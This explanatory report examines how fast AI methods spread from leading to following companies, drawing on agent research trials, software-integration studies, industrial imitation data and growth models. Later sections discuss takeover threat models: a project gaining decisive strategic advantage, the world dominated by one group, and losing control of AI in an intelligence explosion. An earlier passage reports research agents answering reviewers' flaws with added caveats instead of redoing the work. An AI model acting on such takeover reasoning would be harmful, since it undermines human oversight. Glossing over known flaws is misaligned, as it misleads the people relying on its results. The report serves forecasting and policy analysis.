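Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions that had no automatic score. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then marked the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

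They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment and run hundreds of experiments. People had stepped in only for logistics, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions on this point, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

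The agents' main problem was judgement. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

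The result held with a different model and different tools. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, though this agent spent its $3,000 in about two days.

The study's sample of two papers is very small, and the people marking them had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The study is still good evidence that agents could do the engineering on these projects. It is weaker evidence about AI research in general, since much of the work at AI companies may have clearer goals than these projects.

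Agents with these strengths and weaknesses might help followers more than leaders. A follower that knows a method works doesn't have to choose between research directions or decide when to give up on one. It can concentrate on the engineering, which the agents did well. If that holds at AI companies, today's agents could shorten replication more than original research, and so reduce a leader's advantage. The argument is weaker when the follower knows little about the method. A company that knows only that a rival has built a reasoning model still has to choose among many possible methods, and will need some of the judgement these agents lacked.

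### Getting changes into use

Experiments on integration are scarce. A direct test would give several AI companies the same new method, let only some of them use agents, and time how long each took to get it working in its main training code. The closest evidence comes from studies of ordinary software development.

The most detailed study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) per engineer.

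Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after. They then subtracted the change in output among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over the same months. This method, staggered difference-in-differences, separates the effect of AI from changes that affected everyone. The estimate can still be wrong if people changed their working habits in the same month they adopted AI.

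Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute a smaller increase to AI itself, with a main estimate of 1.46 times the previous output. They found little sign that developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request got larger.

The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company turned to automated review, which covered about 19% of pull requests before the mandate and 84% by the end. The share that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and many of their reviews were approvals without a comment.

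After adjusting for size, AI-written changes took about 22% longer to go from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to a final decision than other changes by the same person in the same month. The comparison leaves out any time AI saved before the first commit, and AI may have worked on harder changes. But it illustrates how a company can complete twice as many changes a month while each one takes longer to finish. In Burtsev's model, the higher output would raise the baseline pace of research, but the longer wait would increase the feedback delay and cancel part of the benefit.

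AI adoption raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only by about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. A follower that has to fit a copied method into old and complicated training code might therefore get less help from AI than one with a newer system. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. The feedback delay may therefore continue after people get access to a better model, because they also have to learn how to use it. But the models also improved during those nine months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of learning.

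*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that pull requests written by people with AI help closed faster than those written by people or AI alone, and that most closed without an explicit review. A project can shorten integration by checking less, but it may then discover faults later, when they are harder to fix.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers a setting closer to AI research: open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without such traces, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with them. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

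Faster coding may also add little to the finished product. According to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI coding tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If faster coding were the only change, a rough calculation using their highest figure for coding would put coding at roughly 36% of the work behind a release before the tools were introduced. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it and preparing it for users.

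None of these studies measures how long an advance takes to get into an AI model. He and colleagues have the strongest evidence that AI caused a change, but it comes from a single company that doesn't train leading AI models. That company also has no equivalent of a large training run, where a hidden fault can waste months. On the other hand, AI companies can automate checks that an ordinary software company can't, such as training a small model with and without each change.

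In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Sol's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Several weeks would be a substantial part of a research cycle, but outsiders have no comparison run to show how long the work would have taken without Sol.

### A 12-month transmission, stage by stage

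Suppose an advance takes 12 months to travel from the company that made it, the leader, to a follower. The follower needs two months to learn of it, three to replicate it, four to integrate it and three to train a new model. If agents make replication ten times as fast, it takes 0.3 months and the total falls to 9.3 months, a reduction of less than a quarter.

The saving could be even smaller. According to hearsay mentioned in the previous section, Anthropic reproduced the idea of a reasoning model in about two weeks. If replication already takes two weeks, making it ten times as fast saves less than two weeks.

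The time saved by faster replication can also be lost while the follower waits for its next training run. Suppose runs start every three months. In the original schedule, the follower finishes integration at month 9, just as a run starts. With faster replication it finishes at month 6.3, misses the run that started at month 6 and has to wait until month 9, so the total time is still 12 months. If it could also cut about nine days from integration, it would catch the earlier run and save three months.

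Transmission can approach the speed of an internal cycle only if the follower eliminates the stages that the leader doesn't need. After its own tests succeed, the leader only has to integrate the method and train a model. If those stages take the leader as long as they take the follower, the leader needs seven months. The next table shows how both companies' times change when some stages become ten times as fast. Neither company's time includes any wait for a training run.

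| Stages made ten times as fast | Follower (months) | Leader (months) | Follower's time ÷ leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Replication | 9.3 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Replication and integration | 5.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Learning and replication | 7.5 | 7 | 1.1 |
| Replication, integration and training | 3.0 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| All four | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Faster replication cuts the follower's total time of 12 months by less than a quarter, but it removes more than half of the five months by which the follower is slower than the leader. The follower can remove most of the remaining gap only by learning of the advance sooner.

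Faster integration and training shorten the cycle for both companies, but if learning still takes two months, the follower falls further behind in relative terms. If everything except learning were ten times as fast, the leader could complete four cycles in the time the follower takes to absorb one advance.

The table probably understates the follower's disadvantage, because the leader developed the method in its own code and should need less time to integrate it. If the leader needed one month and the follower four, the follower would have three more months to make up.

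AI could shorten learning when the information is public, because agents can read every new paper and try out its code on the day it appears. They can't do this with a method the leader keeps secret. If outsiders learn of an advance only when the finished model goes on sale, the follower starts at least seven months late. Even if it could replicate the method instantly, it would need another seven months for integration and training, so transmission would take at least twice as long as the leader's cycle. If AI sped up integration and training at both companies, transmission would take less time but still at least twice as long as the leader's cycle. To shorten it further, the follower would have to learn of the method before the launch, discover it independently, or use it without a full training run.

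## Imitation and learning times in other industries

Nobody has measured how long companies take to learn of and copy AI advances across a large sample. Economists did this for other industries in the 1980s, mostly by asking companies. Their figures are old, but they separate the time taken to learn of an advance from the time taken to copy it, whereas comparing finished AI models gives only the combined time.

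### How soon rivals find out

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned of a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned the details of a new product or process, including how it worked, within about a year.

How fast that is depends on how long development takes. If a project takes three years and a rival hears of it after 15 months, the rival has 21 months to respond before the launch. With the seven-month AI cycle from the earlier example, the model would already have been out for eight months by the time the rival heard of it. So Mansfield's figures in months don't carry over directly to AI.

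### What copying takes

In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied the next stage, imitation, using 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated what it would take to copy the other 14. Mansfield describes the results in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

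On average, copying a product took 0.70 times as long as developing it and cost 0.65 times as much. Both times run from a company's first applied research on the product to the day it goes on sale. They therefore include preparing for production, which is roughly what integration means in this report, but exclude any time before the imitator starts work.

That omission matters a lot. If the original takes three years to develop, a copy takes about 25 months. An imitator that starts a year after the launch, once the details have leaked, reaches the market 37 months after the original. An imitator that learns of the decision to develop the original 15 months after it is made, and starts at once, is only about four months behind, although it would have less information and might need more than 25 months.

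The time ratio varied widely around the averages. It was below 0.40 or above 1.00 for about half of the products, so some copies took longer than the originals. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, though not because the copy was better. In many of these cases the innovator had a technological edge, often know-how that it had gained from making related products and hadn't disclosed in its patents. Patents were a modest obstacle, since competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

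Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. They asked how long it typically takes to duplicate a rival's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market, and distinguished products from processes (ways of making things). An AI training method is more like a process, since customers use the finished model without seeing how the company trained it. The table shows how many of 129 industries had a median answer in each range.

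| Type of process | Under 6 months | 6–12 months | 1–3 years | Over 3 years | Not possible in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 0 | 4 | 72 | 46 | 7 |
| Major, unpatented | 2 | 20 | 84 | 19 | 4 |
| Typical, patented | 0 | 40 | 73 | 13 | 3 |
| Typical, unpatented | 8 | 66 | 47 | 7 | 1 |

By this standard, Meta's 23 months to replicate GPT-3 was ordinary for a major process. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first, which was extremely fast, since copying a major unpatented process is estimated to take less than six months in only two industries. But if DeepSeek found its method independently, the four months don't measure copying time.

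Most managers thought few companies could copy an innovation. They typically said three to five firms could copy a major one and six to ten an ordinary one.

Levin and colleagues also asked managers to rate, from 1 to 7, how well different ways of learning about a rival's technology worked. For processes, a firm's own independent research scored highest at 4.8, followed by licensing at 4.6, reverse engineering and publications at 4.1, and hiring the rival's researchers at 4.0. One manager explained that doing research to work out what a competitor had done could also help the firm's other projects.

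These are opinions, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. The sample also leaves out firms without publicly traded shares, so it underrepresents start-ups.

The AI loop requires a company to use the idea in its own research. Selling a copy doesn't show that it can, but citations come closer to measuring this. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that science takes 3.3 years to pass between firms, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies, measured by the most common delay before a citation. Each delay presumably includes the time the second firm needed to do and publish its own work, so it probably started using the idea earlier.

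### Learning from a rival's production

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) compares what makers of DRAMs, a common type of memory chip, learn from their own production with what they learn from other firms'. Early in production, as many as 90% of the chips can be faulty. With practice, firms can reduce this to below 10%, which makes each working chip much cheaper.

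Their results, averaged over the different chips and slightly simplified, come to

experience = own output so far + 0.3 × all other firms' output so far

with costs falling by about 20% each time experience doubles. One more chip from a firm's own factory therefore teaches it about three times as much as one more chip from a rival's.

Suppose a firm has made 100 million chips and its rivals have made 400 million. Its experience is 100 + 0.3 × 400 = 220 million, more than half of it from rivals. Doubling its own total would cut its costs by about 11%, while doubling its rivals' total would cut them by about 13%. Irwin and Klenow write that each firm in the real industry also learned more in total from the rest of the world than from itself, because the rest of the world made so many more chips.

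The data cover 32 firms and seven generations of DRAMs from 1974 to 1992. Firms don't publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares by assuming how strongly sales respond to price. Under other plausible assumptions, the weight on rivals' output ranges from about 0.2 to 0.4. Irwin and Klenow also note that a simplification in their main estimates would tend to make this weight too high.

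A later DRAM study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found less learning once it accounted for firms that make several types of chip. The slides for *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors* point out that Irwin and Klenow covered only memory chips and that the industry has changed significantly since then.

The DRAM ratio of 0.3 resembles the ratio of external to internal gains in Burtsev's network model. The earlier example of two laboratories had an internal value of 0.8 and an external value of 0.4, a ratio of 0.5. With a ratio of 0.3, the external value would be 0.24. The joint reproduction number would then be 1.04 for two laboratories and 1.28 for three, so weak links could still make a group self-amplifying.

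However, a ratio alone doesn't determine whether a group is above the threshold. If the internal value were 0.5 instead of 0.8, a group would need five identical laboratories to reach the threshold. The DRAM estimates also don't measure transmission delay, because the equation counts a rival's chips at the same time as the firm's own.

The biggest difference is that a DRAM maker's experience feeds back mainly through its customers. Lower costs allow lower prices, which increase sales and so add to experience. Under the main assumption about demand, 1% more experience raises sales by only about 0.6% (calculated from the paper's figures). In the standard model of growth, that corresponds to an exponent of 0.6, so percentage growth keeps falling.

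Experience with one generation of DRAMs also did little to cut the cost of making the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable benefit in only two of the seven cases they tested. Burtsev's model depends on gains carrying over into the next system, so the DRAM ratio is at best a rough guide to how much AI companies learn from each other within one generation.

### A growth model with a construction delay

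Growth economists have worked out what happens when investment takes time to become useful. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) adds a fixed delay to the AK model, a simple model in which output is proportional to the capital stock.

Suppose people invest a fixed share of output and new capital takes d years to build. (Bambi's model is more complicated, because people choose how much to save.) If K is the stock of capital,

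dK/dt = −δ × K(t) + b × K(t − d)

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and b is the share of output invested multiplied by the output from each unit of capital. This is Burtsev's equation for a small head start, with wear and tear in place of rising difficulty. The reproduction number is b/δ. The economy grows if b is greater than δ, however long construction takes.

The delay still slows growth. If b is 10% a year and δ is 5%, capital grows at 5% a year with no delay, 4.6% with a one-year delay and 3.9% with a three-year delay. Growth ends up exponential in every case because the AK model has no increasing returns to make it accelerate.

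Bambi proves that the economy in his model has exactly one path of steady growth and that it approaches this path in waves. Collard, Licandro and Puch (2006), in *Time–to–Build Echoes*, explain these waves in a similar model. The delay creates cycles because a burst of investment produces a burst of new capital one delay later, and the extra output funds another burst of investment. People's preference for steady consumption dampens the cycles.

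AI progress might have echoes like this if a company's improvements arrive together in each new model. Someone looking only at the months between two models might conclude that acceleration had ended.

*Unifying time-to-build theory* (Bambi and Gori, 2012) shows that in some growth models, a long enough construction delay can change whether the economy is stable. This is consistent with the theorems behind Burtsev's threshold, which apply only if no part of the feedback is negative. But AI companies adjust their spending when they see results, and a company that reacts to old results can overshoot. Burtsev's equation leaves out this adjustment, so in practice delay could affect stability as well as speed.

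### Which parts carry over to AI

The first stage, learning that an advance exists, is probably much faster in AI. Companies announce new models publicly, and rivals can start testing them the same day. But rivals learn more about the product this way than about the process used to make it. In Levin and colleagues' survey, managers rated secrecy at 4.3 for protecting processes and 3.6 for protecting products, since firms want to show their products to customers.

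Mansfield's imitators had to pay for prototypes, factories and equipment, whereas anyone can copy published code and weights at almost no cost. His ratios of 0.65 and 0.70 are far too high for models published this way. If the developer publishes neither code nor weights, the ratios may be about right, or even too low. The follower then needs scarce chips for its own experiments and training run, much as a chemical company needed a plant. It may also lack know-how that the leader has built up over several models, and a similar lack made some of Mansfield's products very expensive to copy.

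Researchers who change employers can bring some of this know-how with them, but the older evidence doesn't show that hiring is the main way it spreads. Irwin and Klenow found that knowledge passed between countries about as easily as within them. Engineers changed firms more often in the United States than in Japan, so if job changes had carried most of the knowledge, one might expect American DRAM makers to have learned more from each other than from firms abroad. However, Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how the knowledge travelled, and their estimates for Japan alone were imprecise. Their finding makes it doubtful that restricting the movement of staff would by itself keep AI methods inside one country.

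Improving on a rival's advance is harder than understanding or copying it. Mansfield reports that firms and countries that spend heavily on research tend to adopt technology developed elsewhere quickly, partly because their own research helps them judge and adapt it. An AI company that stopped original research to save money might therefore become slower at copying too.

Each new generation of memory chips gave newcomers another chance to enter the market. Seven firms that had never made DRAMs entered successfully around the time of the 64K chip, while five others left. But AI companies use each model to help build the next, so a newcomer would start at a disadvantage unless it could buy or download a model nearly as good as the leader's.

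## How a lag becomes a lead in capability

The best open-weight models trail the best models overall by about four months on general tests. The same lag means a bigger gap in capability when progress is faster, because the leading models improve more in those four months.

If a follower repeats the leader's path L years later, and the measured quantity grows by a factor of G each year, the leader is ahead by a factor of G^L.

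| Growth per year | One-month lag | Four-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 100-fold | 1.5 | 4.6 | 100 |

The efficiency of training algorithms has recently grown about threefold a year. At that rate, the leader's algorithms are about 1.4 times as efficient as those of a follower four months behind. If growth rose to 100-fold a year, the follower would have to cut its lag to 29 days to keep the gap at 1.4 times.

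The formula applies to quantities such as training efficiency. A leader that is 4.6 times as efficient can train an equally good model with about a fifth of the computation, but its models aren't 4.6 times as capable. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how the Epoch Capabilities Index responds to training compute, the three leads in the four-month column correspond to about 2, 5 and 10 points, compared with the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The lead is an even poorer measure of power, which also depends on who owns the chips and what governments do.

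### When the gap closes, persists or widens

Followers may take less time than the leader did to make the same advances, because copying takes less work than discovery or because the leader's released models help them with their research.

The lag in months shrinks if the follower passes each level of capability faster than the leader did, but the gap in capability shrinks only if the follower is moving faster than the leader is now. When progress is accelerating, the follower can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month today but gained only 1 a month when it was at the follower's present level. A follower gaining 1.5 points a month shortens its lag but falls another half a point behind in capability every month.

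The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a takeoff lasting several years could leave one group able to take over the world. His argument required that group to keep a lead of between four months and three years for a few years. He withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had treated a lead in unpublished ideas as a lead in time.

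If a leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If both start gaining ideas ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas are a lead of about five weeks, and the leader would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

How much the leader's stock of private ideas grows depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares companies that use only their own discoveries to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the gap in time stays the same. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the lead in time shrinks a lot.

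One reader objected that spying and leaks might not speed up along with research, so a company could hoard more ideas before any got out. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but wasn't sure it would be enough to preserve the lead.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts copying into an equation for the follower:

follower's speed = its own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. The bigger the gap, the more there is to copy. If the companies' own research continues at a steady pace, the gap settles where the follower moves as fast as the leader:

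gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research) / δ

Suppose the leader gains 2 points a month, the follower's own research adds 1, and copying closes 10% of the gap each month. (Gan's value for δ is slightly higher.) The next table shows where the gap settles and what happens if some of these speeds double. The numbers were calculated from the equation and don't come from the paper.

| What doubles | Gap | Lag |
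|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 points | 5 months |
| Both companies' own research | 20 points | 5 months |
| Only the leader's research | 30 points | 7.5 months |
| Both companies' own research, and copying | 10 points | 2.5 months |

If AI doubles the speed of research at both companies but doesn't speed up replicating and integrating each other's advances, the lag stays the same and the capability gap doubles. The gap stays constant only if AI agents speed up replication and integration as much as they speed up original research.

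The third row shows what could happen if a leader kept its best model for its own researchers. Its research would speed up while its rival's didn't, and both the gap and the lag would grow. Outsiders comparing public models would miss part of this growth. But Kokotajlo points out that a company that doesn't sell its innovations gives up revenue, and a competitor that does sell may eventually outgrow it.

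Copying can also stop working when a follower falls too far behind. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2005) models countries that adopt technology from a leading country, and do so more easily when their workforce is better educated. In one version of the model, followers always end up growing as fast as the leader, because a larger gap gives them more to copy. In another, a country with too little human capital can grow more slowly than the leader and keep falling behind.

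For AI, the second version might describe a company that lacks the staff or chips to use what it reads. Suppose copying can add at most 10 percentage points a month to a follower's growth rate, and adds the full 10 only when the follower is very far behind. If the leader grows 7 points faster than the follower would through its own research alone, the leader ends up about 3.3 times ahead. At 15 points, the lead grows without limit.

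Some evidence suggests that AI developers catch up where they are weak. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares developers' new models with the ones they replaced and finds that developers improved more in the capabilities where they lagged. If a developer's old model was a point worse than usual in some category, its new model was only about 0.36 points worse. But a stronger rival in that category didn't predict a stronger new model, as one might expect if developers were copying whoever was ahead, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small effect. Diminishing returns could also explain the catch-up, since a weak score is easier to improve than a strong one.

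### How long a leader could stop

If the leader stops, the time the follower needs to catch up differs from the lag. Copying contributes less as the gap closes, so the follower slows down. In the example with a ten-point gap and a five-month lag, catching up would take about seven months.

Gan models a follower that is six months behind the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. Both figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model fits these figures only if copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, because it could do much more of the work itself. The lag in months is therefore a poor guide to how long a leader could safely pause.

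A pause also shortens this time, even if the follower pauses too. If computing power keeps doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, a follower that secretly resumed after a two-year pause by both sides could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, although the capability gap hadn't changed.

### Bostrom on lags and takeoff speed

The best-known argument about lags comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project could do so if its lead over other projects became large enough, and a faster takeoff would make that lead larger.

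In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their closest rivals. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. If the leader is six months ahead and takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes before its rival begins. If takeoff lasts 20 years with the same six-month lead, both projects are in takeoff together for almost all of that time, and neither is likely to be far ahead.

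Moderate takeoffs are harder to judge because the projects' takeoffs overlap. Bostrom argues that the leader could still win decisively, since progress may be accelerating so much that a rival only slightly behind in time is far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. The squared growth law used earlier, in which capability reaches infinity at a finite date, illustrates this. With a four-month lag, the leader is 1.3 times as capable as its rival 12 months before that date, 5 times as capable one month before, and about 41 times as capable three days before.

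A minimum cycle time would limit this lead. If capability settled into doubling every month, a four-month lag would keep the leader 16 times ahead. If capability then levelled off, the follower would reach the same ceiling four months later and the lead would disappear. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on whether the leader could do something in those months that its rivals couldn't later undo.

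Ord doubts that growth could become infinite, but he thinks recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

In a reply included with Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies normally spread before a small group can use them to dominate. A small group with better technology does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its advantage outweighs its smaller size. It also usually earns more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

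A four-month lag would become a 10,000-fold lead only if growth were a trillionfold a year, or a doubling about every nine days. A company spending $100 billion would need only a 100-fold lead, which a four-month lag would provide if doublings took about 18 days. Davidson and Houlden's median simulation has software efficiency doubling about every 11 days just after AI takes over research, so some forecasters take such rates seriously. But software efficiency isn't the same as productivity across the economy. A company that could write software 100 times as efficiently would still need factories, customers and permission to operate. Christiano thinks governments would be more likely to seize such a company's assets than to let it take theirs.

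Even an enormous lead might not give the company's owners any advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that an intelligence explosion could quickly open a large gap, but points out that the leader would also have to stay in control of its systems, and an explosion makes losing control more likely. Grace adds that if different people controlled different copies of an AI, it could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage.

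### Does sharing narrow the lead?

Sharing methods shortens the lag, but it can also speed up the whole group, as in Burtsev's model of laboratories that learn from one another. These effects push the lead in opposite directions. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year and the follower is a year behind, so the leader is three times as efficient. If sharing cuts the lag to four months and growth stays the same, the leader is only 1.4 times as efficient. But if sharing also raised growth to 27-fold a year, the leader would still be three times as efficient, though the follower would reach the leader's current level in four months instead of a year.

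More openness would have to speed up progress enormously to cancel out the shorter lag, so it probably narrows leads. Bostrom (2017) agrees in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If developers all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can build systems close to the best. He expects openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress. A laboratory that voluntarily publishes more probably speeds up the field, but a rule forcing everyone to publish might not, since companies would have less reason to pay for research they couldn't keep to themselves.

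Bostrom worries about a close race. He imagines a safety method that takes six months to design and test after the AI itself is finished. A developer with rivals close behind can't take those six months without risking its lead, and the more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without the safety work. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system less effective. If the safe version ran 100 times slower, the leader would need a 100-fold lead to use it without falling behind. With tenfold growth a year, that is a two-year lead.

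Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI, and it lets outside researchers help with safety. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners to win. He suggests that publishing early may be fairly harmless, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. Publishing in the final stages, however, could remove the leader's chance to slow down. But a developer that keeps the option of closing later hasn't really committed itself to sharing.

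More recent writers disagree about how durable leads are. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues against giving up AI regulation to stay ahead of other countries, because any lead this gained wouldn't last. Its evidence is that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, but did not open a durable gap in capability. This is evidence against the view that money alone secures a lead, but it comes from a period before AI did much AI research.

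The paper's figures on the price of running AI models could support either side. The price fell 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This makes it easier for followers to afford what the leader could do two years earlier. But that is a fall of about 19-fold a year, and at that rate a company four months behind would pay 2.7 times as much as the leader for the same work.

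Forethought expects a software intelligence explosion to concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If the explosion also depended on making better chips, power would spread to the companies and countries that supply the chip industry. If it required building more factories, power would spread to a broader industrial base. On this view, longer feedback delays help keep leads small because more people control something the leader needs.

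Gan makes the strongest recent case for limiting what followers can copy. If followers copy more slowly, they take longer to catch up, which gives a cautious leader more time to pause. The argument relies on a model with assumed values, and nobody has measured how much of a real follower's progress comes from copying. If the true share is far below Gan's figure of 81%, secrecy would give the leader much less extra time.

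A laboratory can tell rivals what its system can do without telling them how to build it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can race or slow down while safety research catches up. If each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal capabilities is important. Bostrom also distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about code, but he warns that openness about capabilities could also intensify a race. The spread of reasoning models gives his warning some support, since OpenAI revealed little about its method and several laboratories still released their own models within months.
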